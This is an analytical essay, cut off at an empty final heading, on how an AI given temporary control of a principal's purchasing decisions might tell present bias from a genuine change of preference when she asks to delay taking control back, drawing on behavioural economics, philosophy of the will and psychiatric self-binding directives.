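# Telling present bias from a genuine change of preference when someone asks an AI to keep control for longer

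## Agreed handback dates and requests to move them

A person who lets an AI system make decisions for them (the principal) can agree on a date for taking back control of those decisions (the handback date). A postponement request is the principal's request, at or near that date, that the AI keep control for longer. The principal may have a good reason for it or may just want to avoid a tiresome job that day, and the wording could easily be the same in both cases. Economists' well-developed theory of putting off tiresome jobs is a natural place to start.

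Suppose Ana owns a small manufacturing firm. She is opening a second site and has no time to deal with suppliers, so she lets an AI system run the firm's purchasing for six months. It chooses suppliers, agrees prices and places orders. At month 6, she asks it to carry on for another month.

Ana has handed over authority as well as labour, and people seem to care about the difference. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to share tasks with AI agents, participants made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do and who should keep the consequential decisions. A handback date protects Ana's authority over those decisions rather crudely, since she gives the AI control of everything and then gets it all back, if the date is kept.

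One extra month matters little, but the request at month 7 can look just like the request at month 6, and a long enough series of extensions amounts to a permanent transfer that Ana never chose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. Incremental handovers to AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until the loss is effectively irreversible, without any AI system seizing power. They attribute this mainly to competition, because firms that keep strict human oversight are outcompeted by firms that don't, and they think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. Ana's problem is much smaller and has a different mechanism, so it does not depend on their forecast, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises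 for the mechanisms it assumes.

The cause of the request matters because the AI can go wrong in either direction. If the job is heavy this month and will be lighter next month, insisting on the date makes Ana worse off for nothing. If the job is unpleasant now and will be exactly as unpleasant next month, agreeing helps her to drift. (She might also have learned something, come to care about different things, or misjudged her own time, but the contrast between a passing cost and a dislike of effort today is the simplest one to work through.)

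### A model of putting things off

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that most people asked on April 1 would put it off until April 15.

Ordinary impatience cannot produce that switch. Suppose a person shrinks future costs and benefits by a constant factor δ for each period of delay. Then the ranking of the two April dates comes out the same whenever anyone asks. Such a person is time-consistent: their ranking of options changes only when their information changes. To get the switch, the model needs a second factor, β, which sets the present apart from everything else. If u is how good or bad a period feels, the person at time t values a plan at

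U = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + …]

with β between 0 and 1. Present bias means a β below 1. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), gave this scheme the name "quasi-hyperbolic"; he took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of altruism between generations. It is still in working use: *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) builds on the same β to study people who abandon long plans partway.

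O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, use a calculation to show why a low δ doesn't explain short-term impatience well. A person who cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today, at a constant daily rate, would give a day one year off a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026. Nobody cares that little about next year, so noticeable impatience over short stretches suggests that people give the present special weight.

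For Ana, we can set δ to 1, so the present month has a weight of 1 and every later month has a weight of β. This simplification is common in this literature because it leaves β as the only source of discounting. In the April example, the person on April 1 compares 7 with 8β and puts the job off if β is below 7/8.

β applies to what a person feels and when they feel it, not to the date on which money moves. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a good deal of this in the 2015 paper, and it matters for Ana. If taking purchasing back merely meant a payment out of the firm's account, present bias would have little to work on. The model fits her because the cost is her own effort.

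Whether she foresees her own future present bias also matters. A naive person doesn't foresee it and expects to behave next month as a time-consistent person would, while a sophisticated person foresees it exactly. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) represent this belief as a separate number, the β a person expects to have later. It equals the true β for sophisticated people, 1 for naive people, and something in between for the partially naive, who are probably most of us.

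### Ana at month 6

Taking purchasing back takes Ana c = 10 units of effort, all in the month she does it, because she has to reread contracts, relearn prices and ring suppliers who have grown used to dealing with software. Having control back is worth v = 1 a month, starting the month after. The units are arbitrary. The horizon is 24 months and β is 0.5. The agreement covers the first six months, so the earliest possible handback date is month 6.

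At month 0, both the cost and the benefits lie in the future, so β discounts them equally. Resuming at month 6 leaves 18 months of benefit, so it is worth 0.5 × (18 − 10) = 4. Resuming at month 7 is worth 0.5 × (17 − 10) = 3.5. Ana therefore sincerely picks month 6.

At month 6 the effort is due immediately, so β no longer discounts it. Resuming now is worth 0.5 × 18 − 10 = −1, while a plan to resume next month is worth 3.5, just as it was at month 0. So naive Ana asks to postpone the handback by a month. Her firm, her information and her values have not changed, only that the effort now falls in the present.

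A month later she faces the same comparison with slightly worse numbers:

| Month | Resume at once | Plan to resume next month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 12 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 13 | −4.5 | 0 |

From month 6 to month 12 she makes seven requests, each time sincerely planning to resume the month after. At month 13, that plan no longer offers any net benefit. From month 14, at most ten months of benefit remain, too few to make resuming worthwhile even for a time-consistent person, so the six-month arrangement becomes permanent.

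Akerlof (1991) argues in *Procrastination and Obedience* that small losses from each decision to delay can add up to a large one. If we ignore β, each month of delay reduces Ana's net gain by 1, so eight months of delay use up the whole net gain of 8 that was available at month 6.

Leaving β out is a choice, though, because Ana does prefer to wait at month 6, and someone could ask why her earlier ranking should count for more. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for judging by the long-run view, with β set to 1, though they conceded in 2015 that economists had not agreed on a criterion. A more cautious test rules out an outcome only if some alternative is at least as good judged from every date and better judged from at least one. With β at 0.5, that test does not rule out the permanent transfer, because on any date from month 6 onwards Ana would rather never resume than resume that day.

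In their 2000 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin model a job like Ana's, with one immediate burden followed by a stream of benefits. They use "procrastination" only for never doing a job that the person would rather do now than never. Ana's delay doesn't qualify, because her −1 means that at month 6 she would rather never resume than resume then. A sophisticated Ana with the same numbers would therefore not resume at month 6 either, but she would know this at month 0 and might then want a date that she could not move.

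A milder bias, such as β = 0.9, separates the two types more clearly. At month 6, resuming at once is worth 0.9 × 18 − 10 = 6.2, which is much better than never resuming, but planning to resume next month is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Naive Ana postpones for the extra 0.1, and keeps postponing until resuming is no longer worthwhile. Sophisticated Ana works backwards from month 12, the last month in which she would still rather resume than give up. She would resume then, so at month 11 she would wait a month. At month 10 she would have to wait two months, which is too long, so she would resume at once. This pattern repeats back to month 6, when she sees that if she waits, she won't resume until month 8, which is worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. She therefore takes purchasing back on the agreed date.

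Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove a much more general version of the contrast for people who must finish a many-step task. A sophisticated person's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, whereas a naive person's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. But Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, classified participants as sophisticated or naive, had them perform a task requiring real effort on one of three dates, and found that the sophisticated participants did it significantly later, the reverse of the prediction. So it would be rash to infer from the timing of a handback whether Ana knows her own weaknesses.

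### When a month's delay looks worthwhile

In general terms, if Ana resumes at month 6, the total benefit still to come is B and the burden of resuming is c. If she waits a month, she loses one month's benefit, v, and faces c', the burden she expects next month, instead of c.

For a time-consistent person, resuming now is worth B − c and resuming next month is worth B − v − c'. Delay looks better when

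c − c' > v

that is, when the saving in effort exceeds the month's benefit. For a naive present-biased person the two values are βB − c and β(B − v − c'), and delay looks better when

c − βc' > βv

(assuming in both cases that resuming next month beats never resuming at all).

B no longer appears in either condition. More years of benefit wouldn't get naive Ana to start today, because she believes she will collect nearly all of them anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress in the 2000 paper that whether a person ever does the job depends on how its immediate cost compares with the benefit lost by a brief delay, and very little on its long-run value, so high stakes don't protect against procrastination.

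If the cost stays at 10, the time-consistent condition becomes 0 > 1, which is false, so a time-consistent Ana resumes on the agreed date. The naive condition becomes 10 − 5 > 0.5, which is true, and any β below 10/11, or about 0.91, would satisfy it. If Ana could put the job off one day at a time, with a thirtieth of the benefit at stake each day, any β below about 0.997 would do. The value of 0.5 just makes the arithmetic easy, and the result holds with much weaker bias. The length of a period also matters, because O'Donoghue and Rabin caution that a month of behaviour may be the sum of thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, and that an analyst who treats the month as one decision will estimate far too much impatience.

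Now suppose Ana has no present bias and the second site opens in three weeks. She expects the cost of taking purchasing back to fall from 10 to 8. Resuming at month 6 is worth 18 − 10 = 8, and resuming at month 7 is worth 17 − 8 = 9, so she also postpones in this case, and she is right to do so.

### What a single request can identify

Both Anas have sent the AI the same message. An explanation is identified if the available kind of data, in unlimited quantity, could single it out. More observations make an estimate from a small sample more precise, but when identification fails, more observations of the same kind don't help tell the rival explanations apart.

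Suppose the AI knows that c is 10 and v is 1. Under the naive condition, which becomes the time-consistent one when β is 1, the AI can infer from Ana's request only that β × (c' + 1) is less than 10. This holds if β is 1 and the expected cost c' is 8, but also if β is 0.5 and c' is 10 or 18. The AI could not distinguish these cases from requests alone, however many principals in Ana's position it watched postpone once. In practice, it would also have to guess c and v.

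Other kinds of data can be more informative. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain in the 2015 paper that estimating β requires data on choices between now and later, and on choices between two later dates. Naivety is harder to measure because it requires evidence of what people predict about their own behaviour, and O'Donoghue and Rabin report that clean data of this kind have been hard to find. The economist Freeman shows that the set of available dates can also help, because an extra opportunity to do a job can lead a naive person to finish it later and a sophisticated person to finish it earlier, even if neither uses that opportunity.

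Two economists who did much to establish present bias warned in 2015 that their colleagues are sometimes too quick to see it. Differences in people's preferences and constraints often explain more. Before attributing Ana's request to present bias, the AI should find out how demanding she expects the job to be next month.

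## Five causes of a request to postpone

Suppose the AI asks Ana why she wants to postpone, and she says that next month will be easier. She could be right, she could be mistaken, or she could have talked herself into believing it. She might instead say that the AI has turned out to be the better buyer, or that she no longer wants to spend her days on purchasing. Her request can have at least these five causes, and they affect different parts of the calculation.

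### Ana's request in five versions

A temporary circumstance is a fact that makes resuming control unusually hard now but not later. Suppose an audit falls in month 6, so that c is 14 that month and 10 afterwards. Resuming at once is worth 18 − 14 = 4 and resuming next month is worth 17 − 10 = 7, so a time-consistent Ana waits. Waiting saves her 4 units of effort once but loses her 1 unit of benefit every month, so if the busy spell will last more than four months, she does better to take purchasing back during it.

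Lasting information is a newly learned fact that changes the case for resuming control at any date. Ana might learn from six months of invoices that the AI buys better than she does. This lowers v, her monthly gain from having control back, to, say, 0.4. Over eighteen months she would gain 7.2, which is less than the effort of 10. If she had known this at month 0, she would not have chosen month 6 or any other month.

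If c and v are steady, a time-consistent Ana should resume either now or not at all. So good news about the AI's buying supports a new agreement, not a string of short extensions. (She might want a month to check that the evidence holds up, which is sensible, but then she is asking for time to check.)

Changed values are a lasting change in what the principal cares about that new facts do not explain. Ana's opinion of the AI's buying hasn't changed, but she now wants to spend her life on other things and cares less about running purchasing herself. Again v falls, and if it falls to 0.4 the arithmetic is the same as for lasting information, because v combines what Ana believes with what she cares about. One way to tell the two causes apart is to imagine giving the Ana of month 0 every fact she has at month 6. If she would then have agreed with her later self, information explains the change,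 but if she would still have wanted purchasing back, her values have changed.

With present bias, as in the earlier case of β = 0.5, nothing has changed except that the effort has fallen due.

A mistaken forecast is a wrong belief about one's own future time, effort or willingness. Suppose Ana has no present bias, and c is 10 now and will still be 10 next month, but she believes it will fall to 8. Resuming now is worth 8 to her and resuming next month seems worth 9, so she waits, though waiting is actually worth only 7. If she made the same mistake every month, she would keep asking until month 14, two months longer than naive Ana with β at 0.5.

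| Cause | What differs from c = 10, v = 1, β = 1 | Resume at once | Resume next month, as Ana sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary circumstance | c = 14 this month only | 4 | 7 |
| Lasting information | v = 0.4, because of new facts | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Changed values | v = 0.4, without new facts | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Present bias | β = 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Mistaken forecast | She expects c = 8 next month | 8 | 9 |

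Never resuming is worth 0 in every row.

Present bias and mistaken forecasts overlap, since a naive person is also wrong about her future willingness. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what she would do if someone corrected her belief. If Ana learns that next month's cost will really be 10, she resumes today, because resuming today is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7. If naive Ana learns how she will feel next month, she still doesn't resume today, because with β at 0.5 resuming today is worth −1 to her, which is worse than never resuming.

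### What makes a change of preference genuine

Of the five, changed values are perhaps the hardest for an outsider to recognise.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise building AI systems simply to satisfy people's preferences, partly because preferences change. Some changes come from learning or reasoning, as when a person finds out something about the world or about what she enjoys. An assistant could then reasonably aim at what she would want if she were better informed. Genuine value change, in their terms, comes from drift, a deliberate choice or a transformation in the person, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. If Ana's values have changed in this way, the AI cannot choose between her old and new preferences by asking what she would want if she were better informed.

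On this view, whether a change of preference is genuine depends on how it came about, which the AI can't observe directly. It would have to rely on signs, and three plausible ones are that the new preference lasts, that it also applies to distant dates, and that the person endorses it on reflection.

A wish to postpone can last without being a genuine change of preference, though checking whether it lasts may help rule out a passing mood. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a smoker who wants to give up soon. Just before each cigarette, though, she would rather smoke it, since one cigarette does little harm and she can always give up afterwards. If she acts on her strongest desire each time, she never gives up. Her wish for the next cigarette could last for forty years, and it would still not mean that she had stopped wanting to give up. Naive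 Ana's seven requests likewise come from a wish to wait this time, which comes back whenever the job falls due.

On the handback date, nobody can tell whether Ana's new preference will last. The AI could find out only by waiting, which would mean granting her request to postpone.

Asking about distant dates is more useful here. At month 6, naive Ana would rather resume at month 12 than at month 13, since both are still in the future. An Ana who wants to spend her life on other things doesn't want to resume at either date. So unwillingness to resume even at a distant date is evidence against present bias. Willingness to resume then is much weaker evidence for it, because Ana with the audit would also be happy to resume at month 12, and she has good reasons to wait.

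Someone may sincerely come to value leisure, but only after months without responsibility. Suppose that before the handover Ana had hardly had a free morning in ten years and rather liked being needed. After six months, she loves having nothing to decide before lunch, and she doesn't want to take purchasing back at month 6, 12 or 18. Present bias wouldn't make her reject the distant dates as well, whatever the value of β, so her preference easily passes the test.

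It's less clear what has happened to her. She may have learned how much she enjoys free time, which would be lasting information about herself. Or she may have got used to what she has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If that explains her change, three months back at work might restore her old preference, and she would hold it just as sincerely. She is judging the distant months while living a quiet life, and asking her about even more distant months won't change that.

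Imagining the Ana of month 0 with all the facts doesn't settle this either, since she may have been unable to grasp what six quiet months are like without living through them. Adaptation hardly makes a preference fake. Most people's tastes owe a lot to what they happen to have lived with. But it does weaken the case for treating the later preference as an improvement on the earlier one. (That delegation itself brought about the change raises further problems.)

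Endorsement on reflection is attractive because it leaves the decision to Ana. If she thinks the matter over and stands by her request, it can seem presumptuous to doubt her. But her answer may depend on when she reflects, and on the handback date she has a tiresome job in front of her.

### Temptation as a shift in judgement

Holton thinks that temptation commonly works by corrupting a person's judgement. In his paper on strength of will, he describes how desire can lead a person to do what she now thinks best, although she would not have thought it best in a cooler moment. This differs from the more familiar case, in which she thinks that she ought to do the job but doesn't do it. His 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, goes further and calls this change in judgement the normal effect of temptation.

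Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes the mechanism Holton proposes. People often foresee that they will give in. Because they like to think well of themselves, they are uncomfortable believing both that they ought to resist and that they won't. The easiest way to relieve that discomfort is to stop believing they ought to resist. Ana notices on Monday that she isn't going to open the supplier files this week. By Wednesday she thinks it makes more sense to wait until the quarter closes, and she is sincere when she tells the AI so.

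Liberman argues that temptation works by changing what looks like a reason and how strong a reason looks. Someone whose alarm goes off at seven for the gym has a real reason to stay in bed, but it may look stronger then than it would on reflection. A recovering alcoholic may think he has no reason at all to drink, yet seem to see one when he is in front of a bottle of whiskey. Ana's point about the quarter is probably more like the reason to stay in bed. It may be true and count for something, but still seem strong mostly because the job is due.

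The evidence that judgements shift in this way is fairly modest. Holton relies on experiments by Karniol and Miller in which children could take a sweet they liked less at once or wait for one they liked more. According to Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, strongly tempted children tended to devalue the sweet they had originally preferred if they had judged the two close in value. A child who thinks less of the better sweet has not necessarily come to prefer the other one, and choosing between sweets is very different from deciding about supplier contracts. Holton also notes that when the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen the children's resolve.

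That last limit may not help Ana much. Each month she chooses between resuming now and resuming a month later, and those two options are always close in value (8 and 7 without β), however much is at stake over the whole 18 months.

If Holton is right, Ana's sincerity does not rule out temptation. The formula for present bias contains no term for what she believes is best, so with the same β of 0.5 she might say that she knows she should take purchasing back but can't face it today, or that waiting is clearly the sensible course. In the second case, her present bias will look like lasting information or changed values even to her.

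Holton's account of weakness of will fits naive Ana less well. He defines it as unreasonably revising a resolution, by which he means an intention that a person forms partly to resist desires she expects to have later. Someone who drops an ordinary intention, such as a plan to eat at a particular restaurant, is at worst fickle. Naive Ana expected no reluctance at month 6, so her handback date was only an ordinary intention. Moving it is not weakness of will in Holton's sense, though it harms her just as much as if it were.

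### When the later judgement is better informed

None of this shows that Ana was right at month 0. She had not yet worked with the AI and was guessing how much effort the return would take. By month 6 she knows much more, and always siding with her earlier judgement would ignore what she has learned.

Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than expected. Carrying on would be stubborn. The resolution was supposed to defeat thirst, but the thirst is also good evidence that the resolution was a poor idea. Holton also allows that a person can drop a resolution without weakness of will if they become convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if that conviction is unreasonable, as long as it isn't just a rationalisation prompted by the desire. Liberman agrees that temptation sometimes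 alerts people to genuine reasons.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) treats the conflict as a disagreement with one's own past judgement, and defends staying resolute on that basis. The comparison helps because people have some practice at weighing disagreements by asking what each side knew and what might have swayed it. Ana knows more at month 6, but she was further from the effort at month 0. If she can name something she has learned since then that would have changed her judgement at month 0, the later judgement should prevail. If the only change is that the job is now due, the later judgement has no such advantage, and the nearness of the effort is an obvious source of distortion.

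The case is harder when the person has just learned that the job is more unpleasant than she expected. Suppose Ana opens the first contract and realises that c is 12, not 10. This is a real discovery, but c will still be 12 next month. Resuming now is worth 18 − 12 = 6 and resuming next month is worth 5, so she should still start today. If she had discovered that c was 20, she should have dropped the plan altogether rather than postponed it.

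Holton defends sticking to resolutions by distinguishing between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. A resolution gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider when the desires it was meant to defeat prompt her to. Once she starts reconsidering, the resolution is only one reason among many. Ana has normally started reconsidering by the time she sends her request, so this defence explains how she might have avoided asking but gives the AI little help in judging the request.

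### Parfit's Russian

A change of values can pass all these tests and still leave a dispute about whose wishes should count. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as someone else.

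His ideals do fade. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

Parfit compares this with a promise never to give a friend cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The begging doesn't cancel that promise, because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit says most of us think that a person whose judgement isn't clouded can always release someone from a promise made to him. So if the wife accepts that her husband is thinking clearly, she can consider herself bound only if the man asking is in some sense not the man she promised.

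Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. On the view he favours, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and the connections that matter morally are those of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. Where they have become weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. He claims that this view of identity makes it more plausible that the wife is still bound, but not that it entails this.

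Even if the husband's new outlook is permanent, covers distant dates and survives careful reflection, and so is as genuine as a change of values can be, his wife may still feel that acting on it would betray the young man she married. Whether a preference has really changed is therefore a separate question from whether the new preference should prevail.

The argument gives Ana's earlier self little support. Six months is a short time, and most of her memories, character and intentions are presumably intact. She also didn't tell the AI to refuse her if she changed her mind. By the ordinary standard that Parfit describes, she can drop the handback date if her values have changed and she is thinking clearly.

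The difficulty lies in "thinking clearly". Parfit's examples of clouded judgement are addiction, extreme stress or pain, and extraordinary temptation, such as that of Odysseus tied to the mast. Holton argues that ordinary temptation also affects judgement. (Ginet, in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that Holton thinks addiction, unlike ordinary temptation, typically leaves judgement unchanged, which is almost the reverse of Parfit's view.) If every tempted person counted as unable to release others from a promise, hardly anyone could change their mind about an unpleasant job. The AI would need particular evidence that Ana's judgement had shifted, not just the possibility that it had.

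### Causes in combination

The five causes can also work together. Suppose Ana's month is slightly busy, so that c is 10.8 now and 10 next month, and she has a slight present bias, with β at 0.95. With only the busy month, she would not wait, because resuming now would be worth 7.2 and resuming next month 7. With only the bias, she would not wait either, because the values would be 7.1 and 6.65. With both, resuming now is worth 6.3 and resuming next month 6.65, so she asks for another month. Neither can be singled out as the real cause, because she would have kept to the date if either had been absent.

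One cause can also lead to another. Present bias might lead Ana to postpone from month 6 to month 10, and by then she has come to love her free mornings, so her values really have changed. A shift in judgement can produce a mistaken forecast, because someone who doesn't want to start today finds it convenient to believe that next month will be quieter.

Sometimes either of two causes would be enough to produce the request. With c at 14 this month and β at 0.5, the audit alone would lead Ana to ask to wait, and so would her present bias alone. The AI could confirm every detail of the audit, rightly agree to a month's extension, and still get the same request at month 7, when the auditors have gone.

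## Checking the stated reason against the plan made at handover

The auditors can confirm that there is an audit, but they can't say whether an audit is a good enough reason to move the handback date. Ana would have been a better person to ask about that at month 0 than she is at month 6, because the job is now due.

The earlier formula shows why. At month 6, present-biased Ana prefers to wait when c − βc' > βv, so a low β makes almost any reason look good enough. At month 0, β discounts both months equally and cancels, which leaves the time-consistent rule, c − c' > v. So if Ana writes down at month 0 which facts would justify an extension, present bias doesn't distort her answer, at least in this model. (It may stop her from writing anything, since that takes effort today and pays off in six months.)

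### What to write down at month 0

So far Ana has handed over purchasing with only a date attached. Suppose she also fills in a page. Her firm is about to get a new supplier system, software that will keep contracts and prices in one place. The vendor has promised it for month 5, and her estimate of 10 units of effort assumes she will have it.

| Entry | What Ana writes at month 0 | What the AI can check at month 6 |
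|---|---|---|
| Date | Month 6 | Whether she is asking to move it |
| Purpose | To free her time while she opens the second site | Whether the site has opened |
| Grounds for extending | Extend if the new supplier system is not live, until it is, for five months at most | Whether the system is live |
| Expected effort | 10, mostly contracts and phone calls, and the same in month 7 | Whether she now expects something different, and why |
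| Expected gain | 1 a month, because she thinks she buys better than the AI | Whether six months of invoices bear this out |
| Being held to the date | "Show me this page and ask me why before you agree" | What she wanted the AI to do with a late request |

The entry on grounds for extending matters most. Without the new system, Ana would have to piece the contracts together from old emails, which would raise the effort from 10 to 16. Resuming at month 6 would then be worth 18 − 16 = 2. If the system arrives a month later, resuming at month 7 is worth 17 − 10 = 7, so she should wait. Waiting k months for the system leaves her with 8 − k, which is more than 2 only if k is below 6, so the limit is five months. Without a limit, the transfer would become permanent if the system never arrived.

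Someone other than Ana should also be able to check the condition. The AI can find out whether the supplier system is live by trying to log in, but "Extend if I'm too busy" would leave the decision to Ana on the handback date, when almost any month will feel busy.

Writing down the expected effort helps catch mistaken forecasts. If Ana says at month 6 that next month will be easier, the AI can point out that at month 0 she expected the two months to take the same effort, and ask what has changed. She may have a good answer. Without the earlier estimate, neither of them would notice that her forecast had changed.

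In the last entry, Ana could have asked for anything from a reminder to a flat refusal. People differ on this, and if she leaves the entry blank, the AI can only guess. (Whether the AI should enforce an instruction to refuse her is a separate problem.)

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

The closest developed practice is in mental health care. Some people with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania, in which they are relentlessly energetic, take large risks and often don't believe they are ill. Between episodes, when they are well, they can use a self-binding directive to ask clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

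*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who had been in hospital about twenty times. He thought compulsory treatment always started too late. During one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. When well, he could list the signs that an episode was beginning: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

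Many healthy people talk about philosophical questions. A patient made the same point in one of the focus groups that Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2020) held for *The PACT advance decision-making template*, a form for recording such plans. The patient said that drinking, eating junk food and quarrelling are normal, but in a particular person they may lead up to "running naked around the streets". Recognising these behaviours as warning signs depends on knowing the person's history, so the person has to say which signs to look for.

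Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, when the signs appear, clinicians offer the treatment that the directive names. If the patient refuses, assessors immediately check whether he still has the capacity to decide about treatment, using his list of signs as evidence. Clinicians can treat him against his will only if he has lost that capacity, and as long as he has it, he can revoke the directive. Gergel and Owen contrast this with a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman showed any two of eight signs, including unusual spending and inviting people to dinner. They argue that without a capacity assessment, it is too easy to mistake ordinary behaviour for illness. Ana's page works better on their model, where a listed fact prompts someone to look into the matter but doesn't settle it.

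Vague entries cause trouble. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, where such directives have had legal force since 2008. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", which the patient found hard to tell from the early stage of mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinicians that things were going badly. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks the sister turned out to be right. Both patients and professionals thought more specific criteria would help.

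The patient with the sister also said that she learned more each time she fell ill and could put more into her directive. But Ana has never taken purchasing back from an AI, so her grounds for extending are guesses. She would probably write a better page at a second handover.

Some patients go further and say in advance how others should treat their later reasons. A mental health professional in the focus groups remembered a man who had written, "I will say and do anything to avoid admission, so just ignore me", and thought that this had worked very well. On a smaller scale, if Ana knows that she always discovers an urgent need to tidy up the accounts when an unpleasant job is due, she can write that the accounts don't count. Naive Ana would have nothing to write, because she doesn't expect to make excuses.

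*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to the mailing list of a British charity. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding a good idea and 90 thought it a bad one. The researchers could analyse the reasons of 565 respondents. Of these, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those in favour said that their thinking was distorted when they were unwell.

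These figures may be too favourable. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list responded, and the question began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea". The researchers chose this wording to encourage critical thinking, but it could as easily have led people to agree.

The answers from the 65 people who rejected directives and explained why are more useful for thinking about Ana. About half (33) raised practical problems. One said that a plan written when well was a good idea, but that they might have changed their mind since and not updated it. Twenty-six people said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and 26, including some of the same people, said that overruling it would be disrespectful or would breach their rights. One person, who enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, suspected that a psychiatrist drafting a directive with them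 would press for treatment of the mania anyway.

Academic authors are similarly split. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that 38 included the argument that directives promote patients' autonomy, while 26 included the argument that they diminish it. Only seven offered empirical evidence for their conclusions. Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, despite the law. The survey shows that many patients approve of the idea, but it remains unclear how well directives work.

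The case for overruling a patient doesn't apply to Ana. Most supporters in the survey cited distorted thinking during illness as their reason, and Ana isn't ill. Gergel and Owen reject the comparison of mania with ordinary weakness of will, such as that of a spender who uses a savings account with penalties for early withdrawal. They argue that a tempted person can still think about the matter and be talked out of it, and so can Ana. She can still borrow the practice of writing down specific signs in advance and checking for them.

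Her plan could also become outdated. Suppose the vendor cancels the supplier system in month 3. Her condition no longer makes sense, and she needs a new one. If she rewrites it straight away, months 6 and 7 are both still in the future, so β still cancels. If she waits until month 6, she will be rewriting the rules on the day they apply to her. A review halfway through would therefore be worthwhile, and people in Stephenson and colleagues' focus groups wanted one built into their documents.

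### Questions to put to a stated reason

When Ana asks for another month and gives a reason, the AI can work through five questions:

1. Is the reason a fact, and is it true?
2. Could Ana have foreseen it at month 0?
3. Will it still hold on the new date she proposes?
4. Would the Ana of month 0, told this fact, have agreed to wait?
5. If the fact went away, would she drop the request?

Suppose first that Ana says the supplier system isn't live because the vendor has moved the launch to month 7. The AI tries to log in, fails, and finds the vendor's notice. Ana foresaw at month 0 that the system might be late, but she couldn't have known it would be. The problem should be gone by the date she proposes. According to her page, she would have agreed to wait, and waiting also comes out ahead in the arithmetic (2 for resuming now, 7 for resuming next month). When the AI asks what she would do if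 the vendor finished tomorrow, she says she would start on Monday.

Now suppose the system went live on time and Ana says she wants to wait until the quarter closes. This reason is also true. The closing accounts add a little to the job, say half a unit, and will be out of the way by month 7, so this reason accounts for the new date as well as the other one does. But Ana owns the firm, and she chose month 6 at month 0 knowing when its quarters end. She would still have chosen it if someone had reminded her about the extra half unit, since resuming at month 6 would be worth 7.5 and resuming at month 7 would be worth 7. When the AI offers to finish the quarter's purchasing accounts by Thursday so that she can start on Friday, she brings up the stocktake as another reason to wait.

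With β at 0.5, the formula predicts this. The quarter's end raises the left-hand side of her condition for waiting from 5 to 5.5, but the right-hand side is only 0.5, so she would have asked to wait even without the quarter's end.

A foreseeable fact can still be a good reason. If Ana forgot at month 0 that an audit was coming, the AI should ask what she would have done had she remembered. On the earlier audit figures, she would have picked month 7. Foreseeability counts against a reason mainly when she had the fact in mind as she chose the date, because she had then already allowed for it.

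Asking about the new date helps with complaints like "the contracts are a complete mess". Even if that's true, it's no reason to wait until next month if the contracts will be just as messy then.

Asking what Ana would have agreed to at month 0 helps us judge whether the extension is justified, while asking whether she would drop the request helps us identify its cause. The two questions can lead to different conclusions. If the supplier system is late, the extension is justified even if present bias alone would also have made her ask, as in the earlier case of the audit.

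Sometimes the principal gives no fact as a reason. Ana might say that she no longer wants to spend her days on purchasing. The questions are meant for checking facts, so they help very little with this answer. Treating it as a failed excuse would be a mistake, because someone whose values had changed would say the same thing.

Asking Ana whether she would drop the request has another difficulty. The AI can look up the vendor's launch date, but for this question it has to rely on her view of her own motives.

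### How well people know their own reasons

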